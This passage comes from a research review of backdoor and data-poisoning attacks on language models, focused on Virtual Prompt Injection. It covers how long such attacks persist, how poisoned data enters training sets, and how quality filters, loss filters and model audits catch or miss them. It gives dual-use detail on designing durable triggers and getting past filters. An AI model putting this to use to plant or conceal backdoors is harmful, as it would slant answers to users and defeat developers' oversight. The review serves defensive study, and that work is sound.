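Other results are less alarming. Xu and colleagues, who used task instructions as triggers, found that preference training and correctly answered examples in the prompt both helped somewhat against the attack. Souly and colleagues report that their pretraining backdoors did not survive later training. In a separate experiment, they taught a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued pretraining on clean text. The backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that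 depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data. They also cite earlier work by Zhang and colleagues in which a backdoor that produces gibberish survived instruction tuning and preference training, while one that unlocks harmful answers mostly did not.

Hu and colleagues provide the strongest evidence so far that poison from an outsider can last. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then put each model through clean instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The most effective trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which someone at that company might type during normal work. The attack's success rate on the 4-billion-parameter model was 92.0% after instruction tuning and 92.7% at the end of training, so preference training and reinforcement learning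 had hardly any effect.

The 92.7% figure counts a prompt as a success if any one of 32 sampled answers contained the attacker's command. Counted per answer, the rate was 50.9%. The researchers defend the looser measure by arguing that an agent meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That is reasonable for an attack that takes over a computer, but VPI's 44.5% counts single answers, so it should be compared with the 50.9%.

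Results also depended heavily on the details of the attack. With a rare string as the trigger, the attack's success rate on the 4-billion-parameter model was 10.5% by the looser measure and 1.8% per answer. With the file-path trigger, the rates on the smaller models were 51.9% and 13.1% by the looser measure, and rates across three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

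The form of the poison mattered even more. The best result was 92.7% when the researchers used ordinary-looking documents that stated the rule as a fact, but only 3.2% when they used sample conversations that showed the behaviour. They suggest that clean training easily overwrites a habit of responding in a certain way but does not change a belief about the world. VPI's poison consists entirely of demonstrations, so by this account it would be less durable.

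The comparison is loose, because VPI's poison enters at a later stage. Hu and colleagues' demonstrations had to carry over from web text to a conversation format that the model had not yet learned, whereas VPI's examples are already in the format the developer uses. A smaller amount of clean training also follows them. However, any later training is likely to cover the subject of a VPI attack again, and the experiment with clean Biden examples suggests that honest answers on the topic would weaken the slant. The model saw the clean and poisoned examples together in that experiment, though, and honest answers may work differently if they arrive only after the model has learned the slant.

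## How poisoned data can enter a training set and what filtering catches

Nearly all the experiments described so far began with the poison already in the training data. An outside attacker first has to get it there, and how hard that is depends on where the developer gets the data.

Yan and colleagues describe two ways to get poisoned data into a training set. An attacker can publish a dataset, promote it and wait for a developer to adopt it, or offer an annotation service and slip poisoned examples into the work. The researchers consider both realistic because collecting data is expensive, so developers often hire outsiders or download public data from repositories such as Hugging Face. They also note that OWASP, which publishes lists of software security risks, counts data poisoning among the main threats to applications built on language models.

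Wan and colleagues consider a third route, examples submitted by users. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, partly on prompts that customers had typed into its web interface. Super-NaturalInstructions, the collection used to train Tk-Instruct, was open to submissions from anyone.

These routes give an attacker different amounts of control. VPI needs requests on the chosen topic and slanted answers to them, and the publisher of a data set can write both. An annotator who only answers the developer's requests can slant answers only to the few that happen to concern the topic. A user who submits a prompt may have no control over the answer, in which case VPI would not work. The clean-label attack by Wan and colleagues could still work there, because it depends on the choice of texts. Their labels are already correct, so relabeling every text would not remove the poison.

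The VPI paper urges practitioners in its conclusion to ensure the integrity of their data before instruction tuning, but says in its ethics statement that an attacker faces a "significant obstacle" because the tuning data are hard to reach. These can both be true because access varies by developer. An attacker would find it much harder to reach the data of a company that writes its own examples under supervision than the data of a small team that downloads a popular data set. The experiments measure the effects of poisoned data already in the training set and don't estimate how often attackers manage to put it there.

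Attackers can reach pretraining data more easily, since developers collect much of the text from the public web. The agent backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining data survived tuning on clean data, so filtering the tuning data would not have caught it. Their attack on the 4-billion-parameter model still had some success when only 0.0005% of the pretraining data was poisoned.

### Poisoned models and attacks seen in use

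A developer can also inherit a backdoor by downloading a model that somebody else has trained. In *Trained to betray* (2026), Microsoft researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warn that, with coding agents, poisoned data sets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters) can lead to an attacker's code running on someone else's machine.

An attacker who can alter a model's checkpoint doesn't need poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how editing fewer than ten neurons could turn a capable agent into a sleeper agent. The researchers also found that frontier AI agents could detect such edits by looking for anomalies in the parameters. The work was a research demonstration, not a report of an attack on users.

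Microsoft has observed numerous real-world attempts to use a related technique, which it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. The attacker publishes a link that opens an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt can include an instruction to remember a recommendation for later conversations.

For the user, the result resembles VPI, because an ordinary question gets a slanted answer. But unlike in VPI, the attacker's text enters the input and nobody touches the training data. These cases show that some people want to bias what assistants recommend, but they are not evidence that anyone has done so by poisoning instruction-tuning data. An attacker who can get the same result from a link has less reason to poison the data.

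### The quality filter in the VPI paper

Yan and colleagues' main defence is to filter the training data using AlpaGasus, a 2023 method for training a better Alpaca on less data. ChatGPT scores each training example for accuracy, and the developer drops those below a threshold. The VPI experiments used the same rating prompt and threshold as AlpaGasus. At least seven of the nine VPI authors also worked on AlpaGasus.

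A quality check can catch VPI because the attacker deletes the virtual prompt after the teacher model has followed it, so the response answers a slightly different request from the one it is paired with. For example, a request to analyze a health care plan may be paired with disapproval it did not call for, or a request for a sorting program with code that includes an unrelated line.

The filter cut the training set from 52,002 examples to about 9,200. The paper gives the size and poisoning rate of each filtered set, so we can estimate how many of the 520 poisoned examples were left. The second column below comes from a different experiment in the paper and shows how far GPT-4's quality rating of the teacher model's answers fell, on a ten-point scale, when the researchers attached the virtual prompt.

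| Attack | Fall in the teacher's quality rating | Poisoned examples left, of 520 | Poisoning rate after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, negative | 2.4 | 3 | 0.03% |
| Joe Biden, negative | 2.1 | 14 | 0.15% |
| OpenAI, positive | 1.1 | 12 | 0.13% |
| Abortion, negative | 0.8 | 64 | 0.70% |
| Abortion, positive | 0.6 | 83 | 0.90% |
| Joe Biden, positive | 0.6 | 106 | 1.14% |
| Python marker | not reported | 6 | 0.07% |

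The filter removed almost all the poison when the virtual prompt made the teacher's answers noticeably worse, but it missed between 12% and 20% when the prompt barely changed their quality.

For positive Biden answers, the poisoning rate rose from 1% to 1.14%. The filter kept about 18% of the clean examples and 20% of the poisoned ones, so it did no better than deleting examples at random. Even without any instruction, 86.5% of the teacher's answers about Biden were positive, so many of the poisoned answers were probably close to what it would have written anyway and gave ChatGPT no basis for scoring them lower.

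Mild criticism can get through filtering for a similar reason. An answer about abortion can be accurate in every sentence and still be one-sided because of what it includes and leaves out. An accuracy score doesn't measure balance, and it is hard to say what a balanced answer would be on a disputed subject.

When the authors trained new models on the filtered data, four of the seven attacks produced results no higher than those of a clean model: the two on OpenAI, the negative one on Biden and the Python marker. The other three were weaker but still had some effect.

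The results for negative Biden answers show that the percentage of poisoned examples evidently doesn't determine the effect on its own. After filtering, 14 poisoned examples made up 0.15% of the data and had no clear effect. In unfiltered data, 26 examples made up 0.05%, and 26% of the model's answers about Biden were negative. This comparison can't establish whether the number of examples matters instead, because the 14 that passed the filter were probably also the mildest, and a model trained on a smaller set for the same number of passes takes fewer training steps.

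The filter also discards about 82% of the clean examples. This may not matter for Alpaca, where AlpaGasus was meant to show that a smaller, better set is enough. It could matter more for a developer whose examples are scarce or cover rare subjects. If the filter discards Alpaca's seven instructions that mention Biden at the same rate, about one will remain. Clean examples on the topic weaken the attack, so the filter removes some protection along with the poison.

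Yan and colleagues did not test the filter against an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker could run the same check before publishing the data and keep only the examples that pass. Those examples would probably be milder, and nobody has measured how strong an attack they would produce in this setting.

Yan and colleagues also mention a more drastic defence. A language model could write new answers to all the requests, replacing VPI's slanted answers along with the rest. They did not pursue this because a new source of answers might greatly change the quality of the data.

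### Filtering by how hard an example is to fit

Wan and colleagues used a different filter, which drops the training examples with the highest loss. Loss measures how badly the model's prediction fits the answer in the data. If the model gives that answer a probability p, the loss is −ln p, which is near zero when p is close to 1 and rises as p falls.

Filtering by loss is a sensible test for this attack because the attacker looks for surprising examples. The model gave the sentence that "somehow pairs James Bond with James Bond" a 22% chance of being positive, which is a loss of about 1.5. It gave "James Bond is a classic tale of loyalty and love" a 92% chance, which is a loss of about 0.08. The filter is therefore far more likely to remove the first sentence, which is the one the attacker wants.

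Removing 6.3% of the data in this way caught half of the poison. The model trained on the rest still misclassified 35.2% of the test texts. Wan and colleagues call the protection moderate and note that it somewhat lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. The same is true of their other defences, which are a smaller model, fewer passes over the data and a lower learning rate.

Neither filter is an obvious replacement for the other. ChatGPT should give a dirty-label example a low score for accuracy, but a correct clean-label example would probably pass. VPI's answers might well pass the loss filter. They are fluent and come from the same teacher model as the rest of Alpaca, so there is little reason to expect an unusually high loss. Neither paper includes a test of the other's methods.

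Some poison can't be detected by checking the quality of individual examples. In the dilution study described earlier, a model learned to answer in German from number lists, and a reviewer could have approved every one of them.

### Asking the poisoned model to avoid bias

A developer who suspects a model was poisoned but can't retrain it might add an instruction to every prompt. Yan and colleagues tested this by appending a request for an accurate answer free of potential bias. On Alpaca 7B, this had almost no effect on the sentiment attacks. It somewhat reduced how often the Python marker appeared, but much less than the quality filter did.

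This may be partly because Alpaca follows added instructions poorly, as its weak response to explicit injection showed. The authors therefore also poisoned GPT-3.5, a stronger model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The poisoned model gave negative answers to 29% of the Biden requests. The added sentence cut this to 12%, still well above the clean model's 0.5%.

A current model would probably follow the added sentence even better. But even then, the instruction helps only if the model treats its own slant as bias, and it was trained to treat a disapproving answer as the normal response to a question about Biden.

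### Auditing a trained model

Buyers and users of a model often have no access to its training data and can only examine the model. Microsoft has built a scanner for this purpose. The company says a practical scanner can't assume that anyone knows the trigger or what it does.

The scanner relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the poisoned data. It gets the model to produce text, looks for recurring strings, and checks whether adding one of them to a prompt produces unusual patterns inside the model and in its output. AI News reported that the method focuses on fixed triggers and that triggers which depend on context may be harder to reconstruct. The scanner can't repair a model, so the usual response to a positive result is to discard the model.

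VPI has no fixed string for such a scanner to reconstruct. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, who also worked on *PoisonForge*, report the closest test so far in *Localize-and-Detect* (2026). They ran the scanner on 18 models poisoned to insert a name when doing a particular task. It flagged none of them, and their median score was slightly lower than that of eight clean models. The scanner extracted fragments of the inserted content from all 18, but it had no trigger to connect them to.

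Sun and colleagues propose a method that looks for the affected task instead. It assumes that the auditor can query both the suspect model and the base model from which somebody fine-tuned it. In the first stage, the auditor gives both models the same text and compares the probabilities they assign to the next token. If these are p and q, and m is their average, the difference is:

- D = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where KL(p‖m) is the sum of p·ln(p/m) over all possible tokens

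D is zero when the two models make identical predictions. The auditor averages D over many prompts for each of 141 candidate tasks and keeps the three tasks with the highest scores. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes a model's predictions, so a high score does not prove poisoning.

In the second stage, the auditor collects 90 responses per task from each model. The auditor reports poisoning if a word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the suspect model's responses and in none of the base model's.

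The researchers tested this method on 108 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The complete method named the right task for 56 of them. In 53 of the models, the attack succeeded at least 60% of the time, and the method named the right task for 45 of these. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. When the researchers skipped the first stage and searched all 141 tasks, they wrongly flagged 21 of the 30.

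The researchers tried only the first stage on VPI. In one test, it ranked the type of request targeted by the attack first among 47 candidates for all four pairs of models. In another test, with 14 candidates, it ranked the targeted type first for six of seven poisoned pairs and none of eight clean pairs. This is encouraging because it shows that a VPI attack changes a model's predictions on a type of request that an auditor can identify without seeing the training data.

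The second stage looks less suitable because it needs the same words to recur, and a model that criticises Biden can use different words each time. The Python marker is a fixed string, but it appeared in only 39.6% of the poisoned Alpaca model's answers in the original experiment, well below the 60% threshold. In the researchers' own tests, an attack that rotated among five alternative names for the same thing got past the second stage while succeeding more than 60% of the time overall.

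The method is also limited by its list of candidates. When the researchers removed the poisoned task from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. An auditor can list the common kinds of task, but a sentiment attack could target any politician, company or public controversy.

Jun Yan is also first author of a later paper on detection, *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, published in 2025 at EMNLP, a major language processing conference. Sun and colleagues cite it when discussing detectors trained on a collection of models labelled as clean or poisoned. An auditor facing an unfamiliar attack on an unknown topic is unlikely to have such a collection.

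### Testing a suspected topic and tracing its source

An auditor who already has a topic in mind needs only a few questions to test a model. The poisoned Alpaca model gave negative answers about Biden 44.5% of the time, so ten questions have a 99.7% chance of producing at least one negative answer, if the answers are independent.

But the count is hard to interpret without a comparison. Clean Alpaca was often negative about Donald Trump, so a tester who looked only for negative answers would have wrongly suspected an attack. The most informative comparison is with a model trained on the same data minus the suspicious batch. Both models should be trained on the rest of the data because the dilution study shows that some poison works only in combination with clean examples.

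A developer can run this comparison only with a record of which examples came from which source. With that record, the developer can also remove everything a bad contributor supplied, including flattering or mildly slanted examples that pass a quality filter. For people who receive only the finished model, the most useful part of the record is which base model was used. Sun and colleagues conclude that access to the base version and information about a model's origins make an audit after training possible.
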